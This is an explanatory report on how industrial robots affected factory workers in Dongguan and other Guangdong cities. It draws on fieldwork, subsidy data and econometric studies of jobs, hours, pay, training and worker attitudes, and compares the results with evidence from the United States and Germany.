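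In 2011 the owner bought a semi-automatic machine that glued and pressed the layers of fireproof doors. The veterans who ran it were paid by the piece, and in the first month their pay rose from about 6,000 yuan to more than 8,000. The owner then began hiring younger workers for 3,000 yuan. The head of the unit called a strike, and production stopped for about two hours before the owner arrived and offered to settle the wages of anyone who wanted to quit. Most of the veterans were in their forties and doubted they would find other work, so they went back. Each striker had to pay a 100-yuan fine, and the owner went on to automate painting and cutting.

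Workers at a Japanese-owned car-seat factory in Guangzhou did somewhat better because they had a union that bargained collectively. When welding robots arrived, managers wanted to turn welders into ordinary operators and end their skill allowance of 350 yuan a month. Many welders refused to sign, and after more than a year of negotiation the former welders kept 120 yuan of it. The workforce still shrank from 1,000 to 700 over a few years. The company asked senior workers to resign in return for one month's pay per year of service plus one extra month, but most knew that the law entitled them to two months' pay per year. Someone with ten years' service would get 11 months' pay under the company's offer and 20 under the law.

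Phone assemblers had less skill to lose, since a new hire could learn a station quickly, but they could lose control over their pace. Several of the Dongguan firms switched from piece rates to time-based pay because the machine's cycle now determined how fast people worked. A worker at an electronics factory told Huang that "machines control humans" now, whereas people had once controlled the machine and worked at their own speed.

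Two researchers saw the same thing when they took jobs as general workers in August 2018 at an air-conditioner factory and an office-chair factory elsewhere in Guangdong. They published their account in 2021. On the manual air-conditioner line, each station had a button that paused production, and nearby workers helped a novice who fell behind. On the robot line, people worked far apart among the machines and had to keep up alone.

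Managers at the air-conditioner factory told the researchers that the robot line required better-qualified staff and offered better terms, but the researchers found that it hired the same kinds of people, including students on summer jobs, and calculated pay in the same way. At the chair factory, some older workers deliberately damaged cartons so that the packing robot would fail to recognise them and stop. Managers reprimanded the workers and eventually replaced them.

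### Who got the training

Only one of the eight manufacturers trained its workers. It made high-precision parts for optical-fibre equipment, and its owner had automated to improve quality as well as raise output. He or she set up an apprenticeship that taught workers to change fixtures, adjust computer-controlled cutting machines and eventually help design the production process. This is close to what Foxconn promised its staff, and it worked because the firm needed skilled people to get the most out of its machines. Phone assemblers had little reason to copy it because their staff turned over so quickly.

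When automating firms trained people, they gave most of the training to those who already had skills. Huang cites research in which managers received 32 days of training, technicians 26 and operators nine. Other researchers found that women received much less in-house training than men, because employers assumed that women were afraid of machines. Places could also be scarce. One automation specialist told China Daily that it had taken three rounds of interviews to get onto a training programme in 2014.

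Workers could instead pay for a course. At the Dongguan robotics school that Huang visited, the longer course cost about four and a half months of the average local wage, and a student who gave up a job to attend lost about 14,000 yuan more in pay. The cheaper course could be taken on weekends over five and a half months, but students would miss the chance to work overtime at double pay. The electricians who filled the classes earned more than assemblers and already understood some of the material. An assembler on minimum basic pay plus overtime would have had to risk most of a year's income, with much worse prospects afterward than the electricians had.

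### Would the firms have automated anyway?

Supporters of the programme argued that it hardly displaced anyone, because factories could not find enough workers. Manufacturers in Dongguan were short of 200,000 people, according to China Daily, even though the minimum wage had doubled between 2010 and 2015. The shortage was real, at least at the pay on offer. The air-conditioner factory lost 10 to 20 percent of its workers every month and paid staff 1,000 yuan for each recruit they brought in, while publicising how many people its robots had replaced.

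*Robot Threat* replies that the city's programme had replaced 190,000 workers when the reported shortage was only 100,000. This comparison is weak because one estimate of the shortage is twice the other and the count of replaced workers is unreliable. Huang's evidence on who lost out is more persuasive. A shortage can explain why Everwin automated polishing, which is dirty work that young people avoid, but not why firms automated the work of helmet cutters and carpenters, who already had jobs and wanted to keep them.

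The argument that firms would have automated without the subsidy is much stronger. *Industrial automation in China's "Workshop of the world"* (Sharif and Huang, 2019) concluded from interviews with officials, managers and workers that the city's money played only a minor role. It found that firms automated because competition pushed them to cut staff, raise productivity, improve quality and deal with health and safety problems.

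The helmet manufacturer spent 4.5 million yuan on its upgrade and went from 93 workers to 36. If the 57 lost jobs paid the average local wage, the machines paid for themselves in about 23 months, before counting maintenance, electricity or the benefit of fewer defects. A 15 percent subsidy would have shortened that to about 19 months, a difference that would have changed few owners' decisions.

Automation was also far more common than subsidies. Dongguan had more than 80,000 manufacturers, so 2,698 projects could have reached about 3 percent of them. *Rise of the robots to combat costs and labour shortages*, in The Irish Times, cited a report that more than 60 percent of the city's industrial companies had begun replacing people with robots. The two figures may cover different kinds of company, but the gap is very large. If the subsidies changed few decisions, they probably displaced few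 workers, and most of the money went to firms for automation they had already planned.

Between 2017 and 2019 the sociologist Ya-Wen Lei interviewed 92 local officials, electronics managers, and current and former workers in several Guangdong cities. *Upgrading China Through Automation* (Than, 2021) summarises the results. Many managers thought the government overestimated robots, which struggled with delicate phone parts, and said some companies cheated to get subsidies. They also admitted exaggerating the value of their robots to officials and journalists, because a reputation as a high-tech firm helped them get government support. These accounts are another reason to distrust the official count.

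The same managers said that demand for workers in Guangdong had fallen mainly because their companies had moved production to countries with cheaper labour, such as Vietnam. Their explanation is more believable because it contradicted their own publicity, although relocation can be a convenient explanation for a manager who has replaced people with machines.

Officials told Lei that low-skilled workers were migrants who would go home if machines replaced them. The officials, whose superiors judged them on how many robots local firms adopted, didn't seem worried about the social effects. Workers in their twenties expected to find delivery or other platform work, or to learn to operate robots. Those in their thirties, who had children to support, worried most. Those in their forties were mostly indifferent because they planned to retire to their home towns soon.

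### Dongguan in 2025 and 2026

The city still subsidises new machinery. Dongguan Municipal Government's *东莞市制造业新型技术改造城市试点重点项目增补申报指南*, a call for applications, offers electronics and machinery firms in principle up to 20 percent of a project's cost. The city's *制造业新型技术改造城市试点重点项目资金安排计划（第二批）*, the funding plan for the second round, lists smaller awards of 4.42 percent of each project's investment, with the central government paying about two-thirds and the city the rest.

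Unlike in 2014, there is now public money for training workers as well. Sixth Tone reports that Guangdong province has pledged 5 billion yuan to retrain 3 million industrial workers over three years. That is about 1,700 yuan per worker, a little over a quarter of the price of the cheapest robotics course in 2016. It would pay for a short course, but not for several months away from work.

Much of Sixth Tone's reporting comes from Foshan, another Guangdong manufacturing city, where access to skilled work looks much as it did in Dongguan a decade earlier. Electrical engineers do well in the robotics courses and beginners struggle. Workers sent by their employers often treat the training as a formality. Small firms see it as a cost, partly because each worker usually runs one station and production suffers when they leave it. One man went from the assembly line to technical manager after paying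 for his own training, and he now teaches part-time at the school. An instructor in Hangzhou also said employers who once accepted a technical diploma for maintenance jobs now want a college degree.

Robots did not cause the most prominent recent job losses. In December 2025 about 2,000 people arrived for work at Everwin Toys in Dongguan, which is unrelated to the phone-parts company, and found a notice on the gates. Revenue had fallen by more than 40 percent and production had stopped. *How China's tech transformation is putting the 'world's factory' in a tough spot* reports that Zhang Li, who was in her forties and had worked there for more than 15 years, did not know where she would find another job. It also cites an executive at another manufacturer, who said that one of Dongguan's towns alone had more than 500 hectares of empty factory space.

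Zhang is about the same age as the workers who told Lei they were indifferent to automation because they would retire soon. Waiting for retirement has become harder because China began raising the retirement age for blue-collar women from 50 to 55 in 2025. Some of the retraining subsidies would also not reach people in her position, because they go to companies whose employees earn a robotics certificate, and her employer has stopped production.

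## Jobs, pay and hours in Chinese cities that gained the most robots

Interviews in Dongguan can show what robots did to a production line, but not how the city's workers would have fared without them. To estimate that, economists compare cities where robot numbers grew at different speeds. Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024) did this for China in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* and found that where robot exposure rose faster, people were less likely to have a job, and those who kept one worked longer hours without clearly earning more over the year.

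These results describe workers in cities that gained robots, most of whom probably never worked beside one. The article's introduction repeats the claim that robots replaced 400,000 Foxconn jobs, but none of its results depend on that figure.

### Who was in the study

The data come from the China Family Panel Studies, a survey in which Peking University interviews the same households every two years. The first round, in 2010, covered about 30,000 people in 15,000 families. From that round, Giuntella and colleagues took the 7,098 non-farm wage workers aged 16 to 59 and followed them until 2016. On average, each person took part in 3.4 of the four rounds.

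The researchers followed individuals, so they could compare each person's job and pay across rounds. This avoids the problem that average pay can rise just because the lowest-paid people have left.

The people in the study were 41 years old on average, whereas most phone assemblers are young migrants. The survey sampled households, so it could also easily have missed people who live in factory dormitories.

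### Estimating a city's robot exposure

China has no public count of robots by city, so the researchers calculated each city's exposure from the International Federation of Robotics' national figures for each industry:

exposure = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of the city's workers in 2000) × (the industry's robots nationwide per thousand workers it had in 2000)

Two invented cities show how this works. City A makes electronics, and City B has little electronics industry:

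| Industry | Robots per thousand workers, 2010 | Robots per thousand workers, 2016 | Share of workers in City A | Share of workers in City B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 2 | 12 | 40% | 5% |
| Vehicles | 5 | 30 | 5% | 5% |
| Everything else | 0 | 0.2 | 55% | 90% |

City A's exposure in 2016 was 0.40 × 12 + 0.05 × 30 + 0.55 × 0.2, or about 6.4 robots per thousand workers. City B's was about 2.3. In 2010, exposure was about 1.1 in City A and 0.4 in City B, so it rose by 5.4 in City A and 1.9 in City B. The researchers asked whether a person's chance of having a job fell more over time in places like City A than in places like City B.

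The study based each city's exposure to robots on its industries in 2000 because robots had barely arrived in China by then. With a later year, a factory that had automated and cut staff would have made its city look less exposed.

Exposure is a predicted number of robots per worker, so the formula would still give 6.4 for City A even if every electronics firm there refused to buy robots. The formula also uses the number of workers in 2000, so it overstates robots per worker in any industry that has hired heavily since.

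The calculation also removes any change between survey rounds that was common to all of China. If robots made goods cheaper and so created jobs equally in every city, the results would not include that gain. The estimates therefore show how more exposed cities did relative to less exposed ones, and they can't be scaled up to a national total of jobs lost.

### Why the researchers used European robots

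A factory's reasons for buying robots often affect its workers in other ways. If a surge in orders leads a factory to install robots and hire people, a simple comparison would make it look as if the robots created the jobs. If a factory buys robots because its staff are leaving, the robots would appear to have caused departures that began before they arrived.

Economists handle this with an instrument, which is something that changes robot use but has no other effect on the workers being studied. Giuntella and colleagues followed a method that Acemoglu and Restrepo had used for the United States, and chose the average number of robots per worker in the same industries in nine European countries, including Germany, Italy, Sweden and the United Kingdom. When robots get better at handling circuit boards, electronics firms in both Bavaria and Guangdong have a reason to buy them. But a hiring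 boom in Guangdong should have little effect on how many robots Bavarian firms buy.

The researchers first used the European figures and each city's mix of industries in 2000 to predict its exposure to robots. They then compared workers' outcomes with this predicted exposure instead of the exposure calculated from Chinese robot data. The results were broadly similar to those of a simple comparison, which suggests that factories' own motives for adopting robots did not severely distort that comparison.

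The method could still mislead if European robots affected Chinese workers directly, such as when a German factory with robots wins orders from a Chinese one, or if world demand for an industry's products fell and hurt both factories. When the researchers accounted for each city's imports, exports, foreign investment and foreign-owned production, the results hardly changed. This makes trade an unlikely explanation but does not rule out every worldwide change within an industry.

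### Fewer people in work, and longer hours for the rest

The table gives the estimated effect of raising a city's robot exposure by one standard deviation, measured across all the cities and years in the study:

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Has a job | 81.1% | −5.4 percentage points |
| Has no job and is looking for one | 9.4% | +4.3 points |
| Neither works nor looks for work | 9.5% | +1.2 points (imprecise) |
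| Hourly earnings | 19.55 yuan | −7.8 percent |
| Hours worked per month | 220 | +8.0 percent |
| Annual earnings | 30,483 yuan | +6.8 percent (indistinguishable from zero) |

Out of 100 people like those in the survey, 81 would normally have a job. With the extra exposure to robots, about 76 would, and four of the other five would be looking for work. Those who still had jobs worked about 18 more hours a month, or four more a week, on top of an average week of about 50 hours.

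The researchers calculated hourly earnings by dividing self-reported pay by self-reported hours. If workers in exposed cities increasingly overstated their hours, the data would show longer hours and lower hourly pay even if neither had changed.

The estimated change in annual earnings was not significant, but the estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about 5 percent to a rise of about 20 percent. When the researchers included people without jobs as having zero earnings, the estimated fall in hourly earnings grew to between 13 and 24 percent.

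Giuntella and colleagues think people worked longer to make up for lower hourly pay and because they were more afraid of unemployment. Employers may also have demanded longer hours once their staff had fewer other jobs to go to. The survey cannot separate the two explanations.

The results for particular groups cast some doubt on the idea that people worked longer to make up for lost pay. Hours rose by a similar amount among college graduates and rose most among people under 25, but hourly pay did not measurably fall for either group. Something else about the exposed cities may have lengthened the working week.

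### Schooling, age and sex

Employment fell most among people with little schooling. Among those who had at most finished middle school, one standard deviation more exposure to robots cut the share in work by 7.2 percentage points, or about 9 percent. The share fell 3.5 percent among people who had finished high school and did not fall measurably among people with at least three years of college. Most of Foxconn's workforce belongs to the first two groups.

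Older people lost more jobs than younger ones, and only the younger ones took more training:

| Age | Share with a job | Hourly earnings | Share who took technical training in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | −3.7 points | no clear change | +4.2 points |
| 25–44 | −4.1 points | −8.9 percent | +1.4 points |
| 45–59 | −6.9 points | −6.6 percent | no change |

Men lost more jobs and more hourly pay than women, while women's hours rose more. Unemployment rose by almost the same amount for both.

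The rise in training among the young is large compared with the 3.4 percent of them who normally took a course in a given year. The survey's definition of technical training includes language and accounting certificates, computer skills, driving lessons and adult education, whether the worker or the employer paid. The result therefore shows that young people in exposed cities tried to improve their prospects, but not that they learned to run robots. Attendance at political education classes did not change, so exposed cities were not simply offering more courses of every kind.

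With the extra exposure to robots, the share of people of all ages who took any technical course in a given year rose from about 4.1 percent to 5.2 percent. That is much less training than companies such as Foxconn implied when they said that displaced workers would move up to better jobs.

Early retirement, defined as before 50 for women and before 60 for men, rose by 0.4 points from a base of 1 percent among people aged 45 to 59. This was only a small part of the group's 6.9-point fall in employment. About 4.3 points of the fall came from people who were looking for work, and 2.6 points from people who left the labour force, through retirement or for other reasons. Many workers in their forties had told Ya-Wen Lei that they were indifferent to automation because they would soon retire, but people of about that age lost the most jobs.

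### How much of the result comes from electronics

Electronics contributes more to the estimates than any other industry. In the working-paper version, *How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?*, Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2022) calculated each industry's weight. Out of a total of one, electronics had a weight of 0.37, construction 0.23 and metal products 0.15. Vehicle makers used more robots per worker than any other industry, but their weight was only 0.07.

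Because electronics has a large weight, the estimated job losses come largely from comparing cities that made electronics in 2000 with cities that did not. If electronics cities had some other problem in these years, such as factories leaving for Vietnam, the researchers could have mistaken its effects for those of robots. To test for this, they allowed cities with more electronics workers to follow their own path over time. In a second test, they left electronics out of the exposure formula. In the 2022 version, the estimated fall in employment was 7.0 points with electronics left out and 6.2 points with it included. The estimates in the published article are slightly smaller, but both tests again gave similar results.

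The result holds without electronics, which makes it more credible as a finding about robots in general. However, the study has no separate estimate for the electronics industry. In the 2022 version, only 23 percent of the sample worked in manufacturing in 2010, so the number of electronics workers must have been small. The researchers also lacked detailed information about each person's industry, so they could not tell whether those who lost jobs were assemblers or, for example, cooks in restaurants where assemblers used to eat.

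Construction's weight is harder to explain, because builders use few robots. VoxChina's *Robots as Guardians*, about a study of workplace injuries that used a similar measure, gives construction as an example of a less exposed industry. An industry's weight depends partly on how its share of workers varies between cities, so an industry with few robots can still affect the comparison. Chinese construction also rose and fell between 2010 and 2016 for reasons that had little to do with robots. The researchers describe checks that leave out electronics and vehicles, but none that leaves out construction.

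### Where the evidence is weak

The results for jobs are much more reliable than those for pay and hours. The F-statistic, which measures how strongly the European figures predict Chinese exposure, was 269 for jobs but 12.4 for pay and hours. Economists commonly treat anything below 10 as too weak, so the figure for pay and hours is barely high enough.

One reason is that the pay data stop in 2014. Because of a technical fault, the 2016 survey did not ask people who had stayed in the same job about their income. The results for pay and hours therefore cover only 3,874 people over four years.

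Some people also dropped out of the survey, and those who took part in every round were older and less educated than the rest. The main results held when the researchers gave more weight to people who resembled the dropouts.

Migration is a more serious difficulty. The researchers found no sign that robots led people to move elsewhere for work. But the first version of the research, *Is an Army of Robots Marching on Chinese Jobs?* (Giuntella and Wang, 2019), found that migrants' share of the population fell in provinces where robot use grew more. Both findings could be correct, because a household survey can easily miss dormitory residents who go home and cannot count people who would have come but didn't. If the survey missed many such people, the true job losses were larger than the estimates.

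The 2019 version also found that strikes and protests increased more in places with more robot exposure, mainly because of disputes over layoffs and pay. In its city-level results, the job losses were concentrated in state-owned companies, but most large electronics manufacturers in China are private or foreign-owned. This pattern does not fit the idea that robots on electronics lines caused most of the losses.

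The study's age is another limit. Chinese factories installed 14,978 robots in 2010 and 96,500 in 2016, according to *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?* (Ma, Yu and Zhang, 2025). They installed 354,000 in 2025. Giuntella and colleagues studied the early years of this growth, and cities may have adjusted since. Robots have also become better at the delicate tasks that kept people on phone assembly lines.

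### Did robots protect jobs when exports slowed?

Ma and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about robots in the same period. Growth in China's manufactured exports fell from 30 percent in 2010 to −7 percent in 2016, and many cities lost jobs. The researchers studied 296 prefectures, administrative areas that include a city and its surroundings, to see whether those that already had many robots lost fewer jobs.

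They also used customs records to add up the robots that firms in each prefecture had imported between 2000 and 2010, rather than predicting exposure from a city's industries. They too used an instrument, based on exports and robot use in other countries.

A prefecture a quarter of the way up the robot ranking had imported no robots. With an average export slowdown, a prefecture three-quarters of the way up did better than that one by about 16 jobs for every 10,000 people. Firms in prefectures with more robots raised their sales within China, while their foreign sales did not measurably change. They also hired more managers, especially college graduates.

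The paper gives an average of about 15 imported robots per thousand workers in 2010. But China's entire stock in 2016 was 339,970 robots, or about one for every 3,000 people of working age, so the paper's customs figures must include many other machines or contain an error of scale. If the error were the same everywhere, it would not affect the comparison between prefectures.

The paper also reports that, when the data run to 2019, the same difference in robots raised wages by 0.311 log points, which would be a pay rise of more than a third. The researchers divided by 100 in a similar calculation for employment, and doing so here would give a much more plausible rise of about 0.3 percent.

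Even without these problems, the two studies measured different things. Ma and colleagues counted jobs in a place, whoever held them, while Giuntella and colleagues followed particular people who already lived there. If a factory cuts 100 assemblers and hires 110 people, including graduates from elsewhere, employment in the city rises even though the assemblers lost their jobs. The finding that college-educated managers gained most from robots fits this explanation, though neither study tested it directly.

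### Routine work, robots and income

A more recent study, Niño Zarazúa and Wang's *Automation Exposure, Occupational Mobility, and Income Inequality in China* (2026), used the same household survey for 2014 to 2022. It found that having a routine job, meaning one made up largely of repetitive tasks that follow clear rules, reduced income more for more educated and older workers. Because this loss came from routine work and not from robots, the result does not directly contradict the finding that people with little schooling lost most from robots.

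Researchers scored every occupation by how routine its tasks are and compared workers' incomes. Among otherwise similar people, a job that was one standard deviation more routine paid about 15 percent less. The gap was 6.5 percent for workers who had finished only primary school and 16.4 percent for those with a bachelor's degree. It was 3.2 percent at age 20 and 21.6 percent at age 70.

The larger gap for graduates makes sense because routine jobs make little use of a degree. In China, routine work includes fairly well-paid clerical and technical jobs as well as factory work. The comparison can't show that machines lowered anyone's income, because people in routine jobs may differ from other workers in ways the survey does not record.

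When the same researchers examined robots directly, they found the opposite pattern. Workers in provinces more exposed to imported robots had higher incomes. This is little evidence about electronics, because vehicles account for 97 percent of the weight in their robot index, and computers, electronics and electrical goods together account for only 1.4 percent. The link remained when they left out vehicles, but it weakened when they compared each province only with itself over time, so richer provinces may have had more of the industries that use robots.

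The sample consisted of people who had work or some income from it, so people who lost their jobs could not affect this result much. Giuntella and colleagues also found no clear fall in annual earnings among people who remained employed. Their main evidence of harm was that fewer people had jobs, which a study of employed people's incomes cannot show.

### How robots can add jobs at a firm and remove them from a city

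Studies of individual companies usually find that those that buy robots grow. In *The cause and consequence of robot adoption in China*, Freeman, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese firms that imported robots between 2001 and 2012 added workers, became more productive and gained market share, and their average pay rose. Officials and companies could fairly cite this as evidence that robots create jobs.

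The growth could come partly from the companies' rivals. An invented example with two phone factories, each of which starts with 1,000 workers making 100,000 phones a day, shows the effect. One factory buys robots that take over 30 percent of its workers' tasks. It cuts its price and wins 60,000 phones a day from the other:

| | Phones a day before | Workers before | Phones a day after | Workers after |
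|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory with robots | 100,000 | 1,000 | 160,000 | 1,120 |
| Factory without robots | 100,000 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 400 |
| Both | 200,000 | 2,000 | 200,000 | 1,520 |

The factory with robots has 120 more workers, and its managers can truthfully say that automation led them to hire, but the two factories together have lost 480 jobs.

A study that compared the two factories would make the robots look even better, because it would count the rival's losses as a success for robots. The factory with robots ended up with 720 more workers than its rival, so the researchers might conclude that robots created 720 jobs, when 600 of those are jobs that the rival lost.

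French data suggest that this happens in practice. In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo identified 598 firms with robots among 55,390. These 1.1 percent of firms accounted for about a fifth of all hours worked. Most of the largest firms had robots, and hardly any of the smallest did. According to *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026), French and Spanish firms with robots expanded at the expense of their competitors.

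Growing firms are also more likely to buy robots. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, studied French firms between 1994 and 2013. They concluded that rising demand leads firms both to import robots and to hire people, which makes it look as if the robots created the jobs. They found that exposure to automation led to job losses when it did not come from a firm's own growth.

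The same reasoning may explain part of the difference between the two Chinese city studies. If the two invented factories are in different cities, the city with robots gains 120 jobs and the other loses 600. Ma and colleagues used records of which prefectures had imported robots, so they would count only the first city as robot-heavy, and robots would appear to protect jobs. Giuntella and colleagues used a formula that would give both cities a high exposure if both made electronics in 2000, so their estimate would include the losses as well as the gains.

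The formula still misses some effects, such as job losses abroad. China's exporters sell to the whole world, so robots could in principle raise employment across Chinese electronics by helping exporters take orders away from foreign factories. If the rival factory were in Vietnam, the data would include the Chinese job gains but not the Vietnamese losses.

Something similar may have happened in Japan. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) summarises research by Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, who found that falling robot prices led Japanese industries to use more robots and employ more people, because lower costs let them produce more.

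### The United States and Germany

The best-known American study, by Acemoglu and Restrepo, compared local areas between 1990 and 2007. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent, according to *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026). If six in ten adults work, that is roughly three jobs lost per robot.

The American and Chinese results point in the same direction for both jobs and hourly pay. The sizes of the effects are not directly comparable, because the American figures are for one additional robot per thousand workers and the Chinese figures are for one standard deviation of exposure to robots.

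The outcome was different in Germany, even though it used many more robots per worker. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that each robot removed about two manufacturing jobs, but that new local service jobs made up for them. Robots accounted for 23 percent of the fall in German manufacturing employment over two decades.

The people who missed out on German factory jobs were mostly young people who had not yet started work. Factories kept many of their existing workers and hired fewer new ones, so total employment in a town could stay the same while a common route into skilled industrial work narrowed.

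The Chinese study could not have detected a loss of this kind. Everyone in it was at least 16 in 2010, and so at least 22 or so by 2016, which means it left out school-leavers who looked for their first factory job in those years. Reduced hiring affects mainly the next generation in German car plants, where people often stay for decades. But in phone assembly plants that replace their whole workforce about three times a year, it affects almost everyone who depends on the work, including experienced assemblers who had left one factory and expected to find a job at another.

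## Why most surveyed factory workers in Guangdong were not afraid of robots

Wu and Sun (2025), in *Little to Lose*, surveyed more than 2,400 production workers in Guangdong just before the COVID-19 pandemic and found that most were not worried about robots. Many thought new machines had made their jobs safer and easier. These answers look hard to reconcile with the fall in employment that Giuntella and colleagues estimated for cities with many robots. But the survey covered workers who still had factory jobs, and they may barely notice when factories cut jobs by hiring fewer people.

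Wu and Sun surveyed more than 600 firms in 19 cities, from Shenzhen and Dongguan to much less developed ones such as Meizhou. They included at least 50 firms in each of the most developed cities and at least 20 in each of the least developed. A representative of each firm answered one questionnaire, and at least four of its line workers answered another. The researchers also interviewed managers and workers from 76 companies and watched production at 34 factories. For the interviews they sought out companies that had already automated, but the survey included many that had not. Of the surveyed firms, 43 percent had bought automation technology, and 36 percent of the workers said their own department had industrial robots.

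### What the workers reported

In interviews, workers rarely mentioned pay or job losses unless the researchers raised the subject. They talked more about injuries, tedious work and the quality of the product. The survey answers of workers who had experienced automation show a similar pattern:

| | Better since automation | Worse since automation |
|---|---|---|
| Physical effort | 63% | 5% |
| Safety | 54% | 7% |
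| Working environment | 45% | 4% |
| Interest of the work | 35% | 9% |
| Pay | 28% | 7% |

Some of the machines needed clean, cool, well-ventilated rooms, which also made Guangdong's long, hot summers more comfortable for the people working beside them. Driverless carts and forklifts took over much of the carrying. The work did not always become more interesting. A line worker at a semiconductor factory who had once completed every step by hand now pressed the same buttons over and over, but said "it is easier".

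The pay figures are harder to interpret. About two-thirds of these workers reported neither a raise nor a cut, though Chinese factory wages were generally rising at the time. Some of the 28 percent who got a raise would probably have gotten one without robots. The survey would also have missed anyone who took a pay cut and then quit, as a deskilled helmet cutter in Dongguan might have done.

Only 2 percent of workers, about 50 people, said that technological change had cost them a job or moved them to another post in the previous two years. Of the firms, 87 percent said that automation had not led them to lay anyone off. If that figure includes the 57 percent of firms that had not bought automation technology, about three in ten of those that had bought it laid people off. That would be more than the one in five that Dongguan's vice mayor reported.

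Most of the workers were not afraid of robots, even though about 47 percent believed their job could be automated within five to ten years. Huang cites a survey of manufacturing workers in 19 Guangdong cities, probably the same survey or an earlier analysis of it, in which about 28 percent worried about unemployment and 62 percent thought it would be easy to find a new job. The worried workers were a large minority, but many others expected that a machine might replace them and were not much troubled by it.

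### How jobs disappear without dismissals

Few of the workers had seen a layoff. Managers explained that some firms slowed hiring or did not replace workers who resigned or whose contracts ended, because dismissing people risked a labour dispute. Huang adds that firms usually installed machines gradually, which gave them time to move people between posts and limit recruitment.

This works quickly even where turnover is far lower than at phone assembly plants. One state-owned maker of car electronics lost 50 to 60 percent of its production workers every year, and its managers said they would be happy to keep turnover under 30 percent.

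The firms that Wu and Sun surveyed estimated that a typical robot system could replace 4.2 workers. At the car-electronics company's rate of turnover, a factory with 1,000 production workers could install 20 such systems and cut the 84 jobs they would replace by freezing hiring for about two months.

Xu Yi and Ye Xin, who took jobs on air-conditioner and office-chair lines in 2018, also studied the Guangzhou car-seat factory that tried to buy out its senior workers. The factory paid better than most manufacturers, so too few people left voluntarily for it to cut jobs by not replacing them. A low layoff rate is therefore weak evidence that robots removed few jobs, because the same robots would have led to visible redundancies in a factory where people wanted to stay.

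High turnover can hide job losses from a survey of current workers. In a hypothetical city, factories employ 10,000 assemblers and normally hire 5,000 people a year to replace those who leave. One year, robots take over 1,000 posts, so the factories hire only 4,000 people. A researcher who surveys the 9,000 workers at the end of that year finds nobody who has lost a job to a robot, even though the city has lost a tenth of its assembly jobs and one in five of the people who would have been hired has to look elsewhere.

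Employers still have reasons to shrink their workforces this way. After a Chinese court ruled that adopting AI did not justify dismissing a worker, ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* pointed out that firms often get around such protections through attrition, short-term contracts and agency labour.

### Why migrants worried less than locals

Workers with a local hukou worried more about robots than migrants did, even though locals have better legal protection. Wu and Sun explain this by workers' exit options, meaning the other jobs they could get. People worry less about losing a bad job because they can easily find another that is no worse.

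The migrants got little from their jobs besides wages. One worker, whose child could not attend a state school in the city, paid 6,000 yuan a term for the cheapest private school. That was at least a month's pay for a typical unskilled worker at the firm. The state school in the worker's home town cost 47 yuan a year. At another company, the starting salary for one position rose by half between 2008 and 2018, to 4,500 yuan a month, while housing costs doubled.

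Migrants also had more options. They told the researchers they might sell insurance, work in property, drive for a ride-hailing service or deliver food. They had already left home once for work, so they could move again to a province with fewer robots. A Foxconn worker whom Huang and colleagues interviewed in 2018 gave a similar reason for not worrying, saying that "nobody has forged a strong sense of belonging to the factory" and that a dismissed worker could go somewhere else.

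Wu and Sun describe migrants' land in their home villages as a form of self-insurance, but it may not protect them well. In *The last generation of Chinese smallholder farmers*, Zhao describes meeting two men in their seventies in rural Guangxi in 2022. One had made toys in Dongguan for decades and the other had hauled stone on building sites in Shenzhen, until their employers let them go because of their age. Over the next two years, Zhao kept hearing the same story in other provinces, of migrants who returned to the countryside after turning 60, farmed again and looked for temporary work. Land gave them somewhere to live and something to do, but they still needed to earn money.

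The rules that protect local workers can make employers less willing to keep them. In Shenzhen, an employer had to pay 6 percent of a local worker's salary towards medical insurance, but could choose a plan for a migrant that cost 0.5 or 0.4 percent. On a monthly salary of 5,000 yuan, that is 300 yuan for the local worker and 25 or 20 yuan for the migrant.

Xu and Ye found a similar worry among settled workers. At the office-chair factory, hundreds of long-serving older women who had made their homes in the area were anxious about keeping their jobs. The factory had not yet laid anyone off and was still short of staff.

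### How much of the difference exit options explain

To test the argument, Wu and Sun used mediation analysis, a method that estimates how much of one thing's effect on another passes through a third. Here they asked how much of the effect of hukou on worry came from migrants' belief that they could easily find a comparable job. They accounted for age, sex, education, years at the firm, plans to leave, and features of the firm such as its size, owner and industry. *Little to Lose* gives these estimates:

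| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Having a non-local hukou → how easy a comparable job seems to find | +0.080 |
| One point more ease → worry about losing the job to automation | −0.425 |
| Effect of hukou on worry that passes through exit options (0.080 × −0.425) | −0.034 |
| Remaining effect of hukou on worry | −0.085 |
| Total effect of hukou on worry | −0.119 |

Exit options account for 0.034 of the 0.119 effect, or about 30 percent. The other 70 percent could come from any other difference between migrants and locals, including fallbacks that the question about finding a similar job did not capture, such as land.

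The effect is also small. Workers rated their worry on a scale from "not at all worried" to "very worried". If neighbouring answers are one point apart, the total difference between migrants and comparable locals is equivalent to about 12 in every 100 migrants choosing an answer one step less worried. Exit options would account for three or four of those 12. One more level of education reduced worry by about as much as having a non-local hukou did.

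Wu and Sun asked the same people about job prospects and robots at the same time, so the answers could partly reflect temperament. A cheerful worker might think both that jobs are easy to find and that robots are no threat. Migrants who feared for their jobs may also have already gone home, which would make those who remained look less worried than the original group had been.

Another reason why being able to find other work can't be the whole explanation is that people who had worked longer at a firm worried less about robots, although they saw, if anything, fewer alternatives outside it. Wu and Sun think seniority made them feel secure. But Huang found that skilled veterans in Dongguan were among the most anxious, because robots had made their skills less valuable. Years of service probably reassure people only until a robot is brought in to do their own job.

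### Who was missing from the survey

Wu and Sun surveyed only people who had factory jobs at the time, and they acknowledge that they have no data from laid-off workers. Their results could therefore reflect survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions about a whole group from the members who remain. They argue that this probably made little difference, because growing demand and a shortage of workers made it unlikely that robots had left many people permanently unemployed.

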